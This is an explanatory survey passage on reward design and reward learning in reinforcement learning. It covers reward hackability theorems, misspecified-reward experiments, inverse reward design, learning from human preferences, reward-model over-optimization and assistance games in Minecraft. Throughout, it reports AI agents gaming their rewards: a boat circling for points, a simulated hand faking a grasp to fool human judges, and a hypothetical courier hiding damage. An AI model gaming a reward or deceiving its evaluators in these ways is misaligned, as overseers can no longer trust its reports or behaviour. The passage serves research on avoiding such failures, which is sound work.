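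More rules would help with some of these problems. Sisask and colleagues suggest penalizing a car for passing a waiting pedestrian, or for driving through a junction on red in any lane. However, they have not yet found a general rule for determining whether a car gave way, so they suggest combining self-play with data from human drivers.

Several groups have tried this. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards the learning cars for driving in ways that a model of human driving considers likely. *TerraZero* (2026) cites a drawback of this approach, which is that researchers have to maintain the second model. Another method penalizes departures from recorded human driving, but *TerraZero* argues that this keeps self-play from exploring beyond what people did in the recordings.

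More practice alone doesn't seem to teach cars how others drive. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tested cars throughout a very long period of self-play and found that getting better among cars trained the same way did not make them equally safe among cars that follow a different driving model. The paper describes Gigaflow's varied rewards as an effective remedy. Perception may be easier to transfer, since *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving learned from simulated images carried over to real-world images with light adaptation. Even so, a car can recognize a real junction without knowing which driver expects to go first.

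### Why a simpler reward is rarely safe

A designer might accept that a reward leaves things out, as long as it never prefers worse behaviour to better. As the courier's two routes illustrated, Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost impossible to guarantee. In symbols, two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. The theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions. Once we allow policies that act partly at random, the only exceptions are two rewards that rank all policies identically and a reward that gives every policy the same value.

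Three ways of racing a boat show why. The numbers are invented, and the stand-in reward pays only for winning.

| Policy | True value to the designer | Stand-in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 10 | 1 |
| Finish last | 6 | 0 |
| Never finish | 0 | 0 |

The stand-in scores finishing last and never finishing the same, but it doesn't rank any two of these policies in the wrong order. That changes if we add a policy with equal chances of winning and never finishing. This policy averages 0.5 on the stand-in, which is better than finishing last, but its true value averages 5, which is worse than finishing last.

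The designer could try to fix this by giving some credit for last place. If the credit is 0.4, the coin-tossing boat still scores higher than the boat that finishes last. If the credit is 0.7, a boat that wins 65% of the time and otherwise never finishes scores 0.65, which is less than the last-place boat's 0.7, although its true value is 6.5 and the last-place boat's is 6. Only a credit of exactly 0.6 avoids every such reversal, and the stand-in is then the true reward divided by ten.

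The theorem also applies to policies that make a separate random choice at every step, although the proof is harder. It still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are almost free of randomness.

Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to people's broader values. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe setting and then checking the policy before anyone relies on it, much as Sony's committee did. But they note that some care has usually been enough to avoid reward hacking in practice. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise describes the many known examples as typically benign.

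### When a better agent does worse

The theorem leaves open whether training leads agents from better policies to worse ones. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulators, which covered road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. Some of the rewards gave a goal the wrong weight, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity in too small an area.

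They trained agents on each flawed reward and evaluated them on the true one. To vary how capable the agents were, they changed the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. For five of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, the fall was abrupt and came with a visible change in behaviour.

In one of the traffic cases, cars merge onto a busy motorway. The designer wants short journeys, but the agent's reward is the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks let the car they control merge, which slows the others slightly, while larger networks keep it stopped on the slip road.

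Suppose eleven cars each have 12 km to go. If the agent's car merges, they all travel at 20 metres per second and arrive in 10 minutes. If it doesn't merge, the other ten travel at 25 metres per second and arrive in 8 minutes. The average speed rises to 22.7 metres per second, even counting the stationary car as zero. But if that car waits an hour and then drives for 8 minutes, the average journey time rises from 10 minutes to about 13.5.

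A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen nothing wrong. It is therefore risky to approve a reward just because earlier agents behaved well with it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in today's language models, where reward and real quality rise together at first.

More capable agents didn't always do worse. In Riverraid, the researchers rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and treated the game score as the true reward. Larger networks mostly flew better, survived longer and scored more points, but some agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start, where it could survive without shooting. The researchers also chose the flaws themselves, so we can't infer from five out of nine how often an ordinary designer's reward would fail.

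### Treating the reward as evidence

A designer can have the agent treat the written reward as a clue to what the designer wants, instead of trying to write a perfect one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that designers choose a reward with particular situations in mind, so the reward is good evidence about what they want in those situations and much weaker evidence about anything else.

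In their example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target. She expects grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for getting to the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered. If the shortest route crosses the lava and the robot follows the reward literally, it will drive into the lava.

Inverse reward design asks how likely Alice would have been to choose this reward if she really wanted something else. Let w̃ be the reward she wrote and w a guess at what she truly wants. The method assumes that

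P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is how well, judged by w, the robot behaves in the training setting if it follows w̃. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β (beta) states how good Alice is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each guess.

Suppose β = 1 and Alice had to choose between a reward that avoids grass and one that ignores it. If she dislikes grass, the robot's training behaviour is worth 10 to her with the first reward and 7 with the second, so she picks the first with a probability of about 95%. If she doesn't mind grass, avoiding it wastes time, so the values are 9 and 10 and the probability falls to about 27%. She picked the first, so if both cases were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she dislikes grass rises to 78%.

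The calculation gives the robot no new information about lava, because the training setting contained no lava. A reward that penalized it would have produced exactly the same behaviour there. If the robot initially assigned equal probabilities to a patch of lava being worth +10, 0 or −10 points, those probabilities stay the same.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the short route is worth 15 points before counting the lava, and a detour is worth 11. Depending on the value of the lava, the short route could be worth 25, 15 or 5 points, for an average of 15. A robot that maximizes the average therefore drives in. To prevent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add risk aversion. A robot that compares worst cases takes the detour, because its worst case is 11 points and the short route's is 5. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists other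 ways to be cautious, such as comparing each state with a familiar baseline.

In grid-world tests, this combination gave the robot an incentive to avoid lava, even in a harder version where Alice had built no lava detector and the robot had to work from raw sensor readings. The same caution can prevent some reward hacking. If one sensor identifies a new patch of ground as the target and another identifies it as grass, the robot looks for a target on which both sensors agree.

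However, a courier that avoids everything its designer hadn't considered would also refuse to use a new cycle path that everyone else is happy with. Whether this caution is acceptable depends on how often unfamiliar things are dangerous.

The method also assumes a lot. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) summarizes, the agent must know the training setting, which rewards the designer could have chosen, and how an agent would behave under each of them. It also needs some prior idea of what the designer might want. Most importantly, the written reward must have worked reasonably well in training.

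This last assumption fails in CoastRunners. OpenAI chose the score as the reward for this game, and the score led to circling there, so an agent that trusted OpenAI's choice would take circling as evidence of what OpenAI wanted. The gap beside the red-light line in Tartu was also there throughout training. In both cases, the agent would have needed other information about what people wanted, such as the reaction of someone watching it drive.

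## Reward learned from human judgements: backflips and Minecraft waterfalls

Anyone watching OpenAI's boat circle in its lagoon could see it had gone wrong, even if they couldn't write a correct reward for boat racing. Preference learning relies on this ability to judge behaviour. People compare pieces of behaviour, and the agent trains on a reward model fitted to their choices. Humans therefore set the reward, although a program still delivers it at every step.

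### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got this to work for Atari games and simulated robots. Their method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the model predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person chooses the better clip. The person can also call the two equal or impossible to compare.
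3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

Nobody has to give a clip a mark out of ten, which people do much less consistently than they compare. The reward model therefore has to work back from choices to numbers, and it does so by assuming that

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the total rewards that the model predicts for clips A and B. Suppose the totals are 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the model expects the person to choose A with a probability of 7.39/10.11, or about 0.73. If the person does choose A, training widens the gap a little. If the person chooses B, training narrows it by more, because the model considered that choice less likely. Only the gap matters, since totals of 12 and 11 also give 0.73.

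People sometimes press the wrong key, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. This lowers a prediction of 0.73 to about 0.71 and caps predictions at 0.95, however large the gap, so a careless answer about an obvious pair distorts the learned reward less.

The best-known result is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips, landing upright each time. It learned from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. A backflip suits the method because it's easy to recognize but hard to describe by joint angles and speeds. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the result by eye, so they demonstrated the behavior but didn't measure it.

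### Atari games with the score hidden

To measure performance, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a score and hid the score from the agent. They also hid the signals for losing a life and for the end of a game, since these would have revealed something about the goal. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description and then compared clips. In each of seven Atari games, the agent learned from 5,500 of their comparisons.

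The agent trained on human judgements learned a good deal in most of the games but often did worse than agents trained on the real score. In Enduro, a racing game, it beat a standard algorithm trained on the score. That algorithm rarely overtook another car by chance, so it had little to learn from, whereas the contractors favoured any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. Each human-trained result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

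The contractors judged less than 1% of what the agent did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. This largely removes the worry that human judgement is too expensive for agents that need thousands of hours of practice.

But the Atari tests show only that a reward model can recover a rule that somebody had already written. The contractors all wanted the agent to play the game well. If half of them had wanted it to drive politely instead, the reward model would have learned a mixture of the two goals, which neither group wanted.

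The timing of the comparisons mattered too. When the reward model learned only from clips gathered at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Early clips come from an agent that can barely play, so they show little of what good play looks like. This is a distribution shift within training, because as the agent improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged.

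Christiano and colleagues describe their method as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework the commenter had in mind. In their method, the person can only state preferences.

### The hand that seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a failure that new comparisons would not have fixed. A simulated robot hand was supposed to pick up an object, and people judged it from video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the image to make depth easier to judge.

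The reward model may have correctly predicted the judges' preferences here, since they preferred a clip in which the hand seemed to hold something. A learned reward can therefore be wrong either because the model mispredicts the judges or because the judges misjudge the behaviour. Collecting more comparisons helps with the first problem but only reinforces the second.

*When Your AIs Deceive You*, a later analysis, generalizes the example. Training an AI on evaluators' feedback can encourage bad behavior that looks better to them than it is. If residents rate a robot courier from doorstep photographs, it could flatten their flowers and still get full marks by hiding the damage behind the parcel.

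Adding white lines was an easy fix, but someone first had to notice that the hand was empty. Anyone can check an object's position in a simulator, but it is much harder to check whether a plausible medical recommendation was good for the patient.

### Open-ended requests in a playhouse

A reward model trained for backflips can't be used for any other goal. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) wanted one agent that could handle whatever a person asked for. The agent and the person each control a figure in a simulated house full of furniture and toys, and they can talk by text. The person might ask the agent to hand over a cup, make a row of yellow fruit or say what colour something is.

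Such requests are hard to turn into a written rule. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the example of a request to put a ball close to a box. Putting the ball inside the box would get it as close as possible, but most people who ask for this want the ball next to the box.

The agent first learned by imitating people who had played together, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. Without this stage it would have moved at random and talked nonsense, and judges could not have given useful feedback. People then watched recordings of the agent and marked the moments when it made clear progress or a clear mistake.

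The team used marks within one recording because two recordings were rarely comparable. One person might have asked for a tower and another might have asked what colour a lamp was. A positive mark means the judge prefers the situation after it to the one before, so the same preference formula applies to two moments of one recording instead of two clips.

The resulting model gives every moment a value U, and the agent's reward at each step is the change in U. Suppose the agent has to put a roll of tissue in the bath, and U starts at 0. U rises to 1 when the agent picks up the roll, falls to 0.2 when the agent drops it, and reaches 2 when the roll lands in the bath. The rewards are +1, −0.8 and +1.8, which add up to 2. As with Sophy's passing bonus, an agent that repeats the same gain and loss earns nothing overall.

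In live tests, people gave the trained agent instructions for five minutes at a time and judged the result. It succeeded in 89% of cases, a little over nine-tenths of the success rate of people in the same role.

The result most relevant to the commenter's idea comes from a comparison agent that also began with imitation but was then trained with written rewards on six types of task, such as lifting a named object or counting things. It did well on those six types but poorly on requests that people made up. The written rewards were correct, but success on six tidy types of task didn't prepare the agent for the variety of things people ask. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the gap comes from the kind of reward and how much from the narrower practice, because the agents differed in both. Training on many more written tasks, as in XLand, might have closed part of the gap.

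The team also repeated the whole cycle for one kind of request, building towers. After each round, people worked with the improved agent and marked its new mistakes.

| Who built the tower | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Agent after imitation only | 28% |
| Agent after one round of feedback | 57% |
| Agent after two rounds | 72% |
| People | 61% |

Each round used more than 50,000 new recordings, all for one kind of request. In total, the project collected over 25 years of interaction, and judges made about 5.1 million marks. Although a backflip takes little feedback to teach, an agent that has to understand almost anything evidently needs a lot.

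The agent also got little practice at asking what people meant, because during reinforcement learning the simulator replayed people's recorded instructions and nobody was there to answer questions. Another weakness the team mentions is that judges may mark what looks bad at the time. An agent that has learned to avoid such marks might refuse to take down a crooked tower, even when rebuilding it is the only way to make it taller.

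### Minecraft tasks without a reward

The BASALT contests tested how well outside teams could do with far less human help. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes four Minecraft tasks, each with a short description and no reward function: find a cave, make a waterfall, build an animal pen in a village, and build a village house. *Learning Mobile Manipulation* (2022) quotes the official wording of the waterfall task, which asks for a "beautiful waterfall" and then a "scenic picture" of it, and no program in the game can test for either.

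Contractors watched videos of two entries attempting the same task and decided which had done better. The organizers needed thousands of these comparisons for a stable ranking. The teams got 40 to 80 human demonstrations per task and could use up to ten hours of further feedback and four days of computing.

According to *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the organizers' own agent, trained to imitate demonstrations, learned to walk up to waterfalls but typically didn't make any. People place water only once or twice in thousands of actions, so an agent that copies the average action is unlikely to do it. Never placing water hardly affects how closely the agent matches the demonstrations, but it makes the agent fail the task completely.

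Ten teams entered all four tasks, and the top three were good at different ones. The scores below are relative to the other entries, so zero is the contest average.

| Entry | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS (first) | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| Obsidian (second) | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| NotYourRL (third) | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Organizers' imitation agent | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 |

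KAIROS won the waterfall task by a wide margin, but its agent learned only part of the job. The team labelled about 82,000 images so that a network could recognize features such as mountains and water, and trained another network to walk to a good spot. They wrote most of the remaining steps by hand. This approach works well for a task thought through in advance, but the team would have to start again for the next one.

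Only NotYourRL trained a reward model as Christiano and colleagues had, and it dropped the model from its final entry. The model picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time but didn't visibly improve the agent. The team was short of time, so it generated the preferences automatically, assuming that human clips were better than the agent's and later clips better than earlier ones. A model can get most such pairs right by recognizing human play, without learning anything about waterfalls, so the failure is weak evidence about how well real human judgements would have worked.

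All entrants fell well short of human performance. Shah and colleagues report that even at finding a cave, which was meant to be the easiest task, the best agents succeeded far less often than humans. No entrant made much progress on the house task. The playhouse agent came much closer to human performance, but it learned from years of recorded interaction and worked in a simpler world.

A second contest, again judged by people, followed in 2022. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the contest encouraged teams to start from foundation models, large networks already trained on broad data, and refine them with human feedback. This has become the usual approach, and by 2025 models were also doing some of the judging, as in SIMA 2's practice loop.

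### Too much of a learned reward

Training an agent for too long on a reasonably good reward model leads to over-optimization. The predicted reward keeps rising, but the behaviour eventually gets worse because the agent increasingly finds cases where the model is wrong.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models that answer written requests. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of the labels. They then trained a policy to score well on one of the smaller models and used the gold model to check whether the policy's answers had really improved.

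They plotted the gold score against the policy's distance from where it started. The usual measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two policies behave identically and grows as the new policy favours answers that the old one rarely gave. Gao and colleagues take its square root and call it d. For reinforcement learning, the gold score then follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

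where log is the natural logarithm. The constant α (alpha) describes how quickly the score rises at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down later. The starting policy has a score of zero. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

| Distance d | True reward R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

The true reward peaks where its slope, α − β log d − β, is zero. This gives log d = α/β − 1 = 1, so d is e, or about 2.7. The true reward falls back to zero when log d = α/β = 2, or d is about 7.4. At that point the agent is no better than it was before training, and beyond it the agent is worse.

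Better reward models move the peak further out and raise it. For reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same across reward model sizes, while β was smaller for larger models. If β fell to 0.4, the peak would move out to 4.5 and the best true reward would rise from 1.36 to 1.79. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models were hardly better than guessing.

A common safeguard is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments the penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, and it didn't produce a better result at any given distance from the starting policy. Stopping early is sound advice, but a team can't tell when to stop from the predicted reward, which is still rising when the true reward begins to fall. To find that point, the team has to ask for more judgements from the people whose judgements the reward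 model is meant to predict.

More reassuringly, a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and exploited the reward model no more. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, by contrast, had found that larger networks often did worse on flawed written rewards. But two policy sizes are too few to conclude that capable agents are safer with learned rewards.

The experiment also leaves out much of what makes people difficult as judges. The gold model's judgements are always consistent and count as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues therefore measured only the first kind of error, in which the reward model mispredicts the judgements it was trained on. The empty robot hand would have counted as a success if the gold model had rated it as one. They also warn that the formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely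 steep rise.

Later work suggests that the same curve appears even without a separate reward model. Some newer methods adjust the policy directly on people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits their results, with GPT-4 judging the outputs.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons in their 2022 work but found no explicit law for its effect. It is therefore still unclear how many human judgements are enough for a given amount of training, which anyone paying for them would want to know.

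### Asking for reasons

In the 2017 work, judges could say only which clip was better. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, also ask judges why they preferred it. They tested this with real users on a car-racing game and used the game's score only to evaluate the result.

Their method first trains a network to predict what will happen after each action, using recordings of past driving that contain no rewards. The network then serves as a rough simulator, in which a person drives for a few minutes and is free to crash. The person then compares pairs of clips from the drive and can also mark the worse one as unsafe, for instance because the car went onto the grass.

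The reason for a preference changes the reward model's target. In one example setting, the target probability is 0.75 for an ordinary preference for clip A and 1 for a preference based on safety. In the 2017 formula, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 between the two clips' total predicted rewards. No finite gap gives a probability of exactly 1, so training keeps widening the gap, and the unsafe clip ends up with a much lower reward. To drive, the agent tries out sequences of actions in the learned simulator and picks one with a high predicted reward.

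In the experiments, giving reasons could make the agent considerably safer in the ways the user mentioned, though it sometimes made the agent perform worse or behave less safely in other ways. This is useful for the courier because a resident who prefers route A could add that route B went through the garden, and the model wouldn't have to guess whether the resident objected to the garden or the noise. But the designers still decide which reasons users can choose from. The rough simulator also has to show the dangers accurately, since users can't object to a hazard they never see.

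### Measured signals, steered by the user

Silver and Sutton object to preference learning for a different reason. When an expert approves or rejects a proposal before anyone has tried it, the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They think this limits what agents can achieve. The objection applies less to the backflip, where the judges saw the actual flip, than to a chatbot's advice, which a rater usually scores without knowing whether it worked.

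Their alternative, which they call bi-level optimization, is the reward built from measurements and adjusted by the user's feedback. At the lower level, the agent learns from the measured signals, which are plentiful. At the upper level, the system changes the reward to make users more satisfied. A person learning Spanish might start with an agent that maximizes test scores. If they complain that they still can't order a coffee, the system could give conversation more weight in the reward. A small amount of human feedback would then guide a large amount of practice, which is close to what the commenter hoped for.

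Silver and Sutton also present this as a safety feature. If an agent began to turn everything into paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it did too much harm. They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when someone exploits a loophole. They admit that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of such agents, argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the upper level doesn't help. He imagines a user with two buttons, "good" and "bad", and a system that uses them to set the weights on 100 measurements, from body mass index to company profits. If every combination of weights would make a very capable agent dangerous, no method of choosing among them will make it safe. For example, an agent that maximizes measured fitness might have reason to force its user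 to exercise.

Byrnes considers rewards that cover only the next hour, which would give the agent less reason to seize control but would also rule out the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He thinks a safe reward probably exists, perhaps one modelled on the drives that make people care about each other, but that nobody yet knows how to write it.

Byrnes's argument depends heavily on the word "every". He gives examples of single measurements that go wrong, which doesn't prove that all combinations do, particularly if some give great weight to signs of distress. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues partly supports him, since a simplified reward will almost always rank some behaviour wrongly, but a wrong ranking needn't be a catastrophe. Silver and Sutton offer only a sketch, without an experiment, and Byrnes says he had to guess at some of the details.

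Sutton replied on X in April 2025 and Byrnes answered him there, according to a note added to the post. In the post's comments, a reader suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before agents can become extremely capable, so the tools for safety would arrive in time. Byrnes answered that he, Silver and Sutton are discussing later agents, which would get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. He doesn't think that success in fixing the language models of 2025 is much evidence about those agents.

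Both sides agree that users can correct a reward only while their feedback still reflects what is happening. Silver and Sutton note that one could treat the user's feedback as the agent's overall objective and the measurements as a means to it. The agent would then gain from anything that makes users report being satisfied, including hiding whatever they would complain about. The robot hand similarly satisfied its judges until somebody looked at it from another angle.

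## A Minecraft building assistant that must infer what its user wants

In an assistance game, the person and the agent act in the same world, and whatever the person does there, including answering a question or undoing a mistake, is evidence of what they want. In preference learning, by contrast, people judge what the agent did without taking part in the task.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the framework the name that the commenter used in 2021. For years, researchers could solve only very small versions of it, usually with about ten possible goals. In 2025, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, used it to train an assistant that helps a person build a house in Minecraft without knowing in advance what the house should look like.

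### A shared reward that only one player knows

At each step, the human takes an action a_H and the machine takes an action a_R in the current state s. Both then receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where θ (theta) stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, while the machine knows only how likely each possible θ is. The best pair of policies maximizes

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ) ].

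This is the usual expected discounted return, except that it depends on two policies and also averages over the possible values of θ.

The formula gives both players a reason to learn, ask or teach, though it includes no explicit term for any of them. The machine loses reward when it guesses wrong, so it gains by watching, asking or waiting whenever that would lose less reward than the likely mistake. The human gains by making their wishes easy to infer.

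The framework builds on an older method, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour and gives it to the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot using this method could watch a person's morning routine and learn to want coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's goal is for the person to get coffee. The older method also assumes that people act as they would if they were alone, so it doesn't account for people changing their behaviour to teach the machine.

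To show why teaching matters, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a person who makes two items of stationery before a robot makes many more. The person can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of both. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot might take this as a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person gives up 0.04 by making one of each, the robot infers that they hardly mind which they get and makes 50 of both, worth 50, which is 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

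In preference learning the agent trains to get good ratings, whereas in an assistance game it treats a rating only as evidence about θ. A courier that hid a trampled flowerbed would still lose points for the damage, even if the resident was delighted. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that this removes the incentive to deceive. They add that a chatbot has little reason to ask what the user meant when its replies are rated one at a time.

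However, something has to compute the reward from the true θ during training. If no person or program detects the flowerbed, the assistant can't lose points over it. The basic model also assumes a single human whose wishes stay fixed, so it doesn't cover residents who disagree or change their minds.

### What one move can reveal

Suppose a player wants to build either a long hut or a tower, and both are equally likely. The assistant can place one block, which earns +1 if it suits the building and −1 if it doesn't. If the assistant acts immediately, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

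Instead it waits, and the player puts a second block beside the first. Someone building a hut makes this move with a probability of 0.8, and someone building a tower with a probability of 0.2. Bayes' rule gives

P(hut | move) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

A block that suits the hut is now worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. If the player had instead stacked the second block on the first, a block that suits a tower would have been worth the same 0.6. Watching one move is therefore worth 0.6 either way.

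The assistant could also ask the player. A clear answer would raise the expected value from 0.6 to 1, so asking is worthwhile if the player's lost time and annoyance reduce that value by less than 0.4.

If this player always starts with a row, whatever they are building, the move is equally likely under both goals. The correct probability is then still 0.5, and the assistant's block is worth 0. But the assistant doesn't know about the habit and calculates that its block is worth 0.6. It would also decide against asking a question that carries a penalty of 0.5, although the answer would be worth 1. If the player adds another block to the row, the assistant's confidence rises to 94%, even though it has learned nothing about the goal. Watching longer makes an assistant with the wrong model of its user more confident but no more accurate.

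### Why ordinary reinforcement learning built almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues' game takes place on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. The human player sees the plan of a house, but the assistant doesn't, and the two can't talk. The houses come from a collection that people built in Minecraft, and the team kept some of them for testing. There are over 10^400 possible goals, far too many for an assistant to compare one by one.

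The reward is the reduction in edit distance. The edit distance d(s, θ) is the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the current state into the planned house. If s′ is the state after both players have acted, then

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ).

A correct block earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. (The paper prints the two distances in the opposite order, which would reward mistakes, but its text makes the intention clear.)

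The team first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but built essentially nothing when it couldn't. Its difficulty was therefore in working out the goal.

Laidlaw and colleagues blame the noisy reward. It is noisy because it depends partly on what the human does, which the assistant controls only indirectly, and because a sensible guess about the plan can still be wrong. Early in training, most blocks the assistant places are wrong, so it learns to stop placing them and never gets the practice it would need to guess better.

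Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and adding a training signal for correct blocks, helped a little. But the team warns that this reward might give the assistant a reason to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

### Predicting the house before planning

AssistanceZero, the team's algorithm, learns to predict the house the person wants separately from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess by simulating sequences of moves and choosing a promising one. AlphaZero can simulate a game because it is given the rules, including what counts as a win. The Minecraft assistant is not told what the person will do next or which blocks will earn reward.

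AssistanceZero therefore trains one network to produce four outputs:

- the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house
- the person's probable next action
- promising actions for the assistant
- the reward it can expect from the current situation onwards

The first two make the simulation possible. Suppose the network assigns a 70% probability to the plan having planks in a certain empty cell. Placing planks there has an average value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so it is probably worth doing. At 40%, the average value is −0.2, and the assistant does better to dig the foundations or wait for the person to reveal more.

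The training program has the actual house plans and teaches the network to predict them by comparing its predictions with those plans. The network therefore gets clear feedback even from an attempt in which it placed no blocks. XLand's simulator gave its agents similar help.

The table shows results for houses outside the training set, with a simulated person who had learned to imitate human players. The number of actions includes only blocks the simulated person placed or broke.

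| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the two additions | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person did about a fifth less work, and more of the house got built. The results were the same when AssistanceZero stopped simulating future moves after training, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during play.

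### From a simulated person to real players

The assistant needs a simulated partner for training because real people couldn't play enough games. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the behaviour of eight simulated partners with that of real players.

Two of the models learned to build by maximizing the reward, as an ideal player would, but they built much too fast to resemble real players. After three minutes, the better of them had finished 82% of a house on average, while real players had finished 25%. Models that imitated recordings of people predicted individual actions far better, but their small errors accumulated, and the one trained on all the recordings finished only 9% in the same time. The best compromise used imitation to suggest actions and then planned ahead to choose among them. It finished 26% in three minutes and 91% in twenty, by which time real players had finished 95%.

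Assistants that trained with the ideal players did worst when paired with the other models. This is another example of the habit problem, since an assistant that expects efficient play can misread someone who is slow or untidy. The better models were based on recordings of only five people in 18 building sessions.

Sixteen people then tried AssistanceZero. Each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with a human expert, and with an assistant trained by imitation, in varying order. They didn't know which assistant was which. On a five-point scale for helpfulness, they rated the expert 4.0, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the imitation-trained assistant 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

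Participants particularly liked how the assistant responded to corrections. Once, it made the walls too tall, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. It had no rule for this, but in training, a broken block had been good evidence that similar blocks were also wrong.

This is the best evidence so far that a machine can learn in simulation to help real people with goals it hasn't seen. But the experimenters assigned each participant a house plan and displayed it in the game as a transparent blueprint, so the goal was exact and nobody had reason to change it halfway through. In contrast, someone who just wants a cosy cottage may not know what kind of roof they want until they see one they dislike.

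The imitator also doesn't fully substitute for preference learning. Laidlaw and colleagues left out training on human ratings because they thought single moves, such as a step to the left, would be too hard to judge. So the comparison doesn't show that assistance games beat the best version of the usual method.

### The proposal to add assistants to XLand

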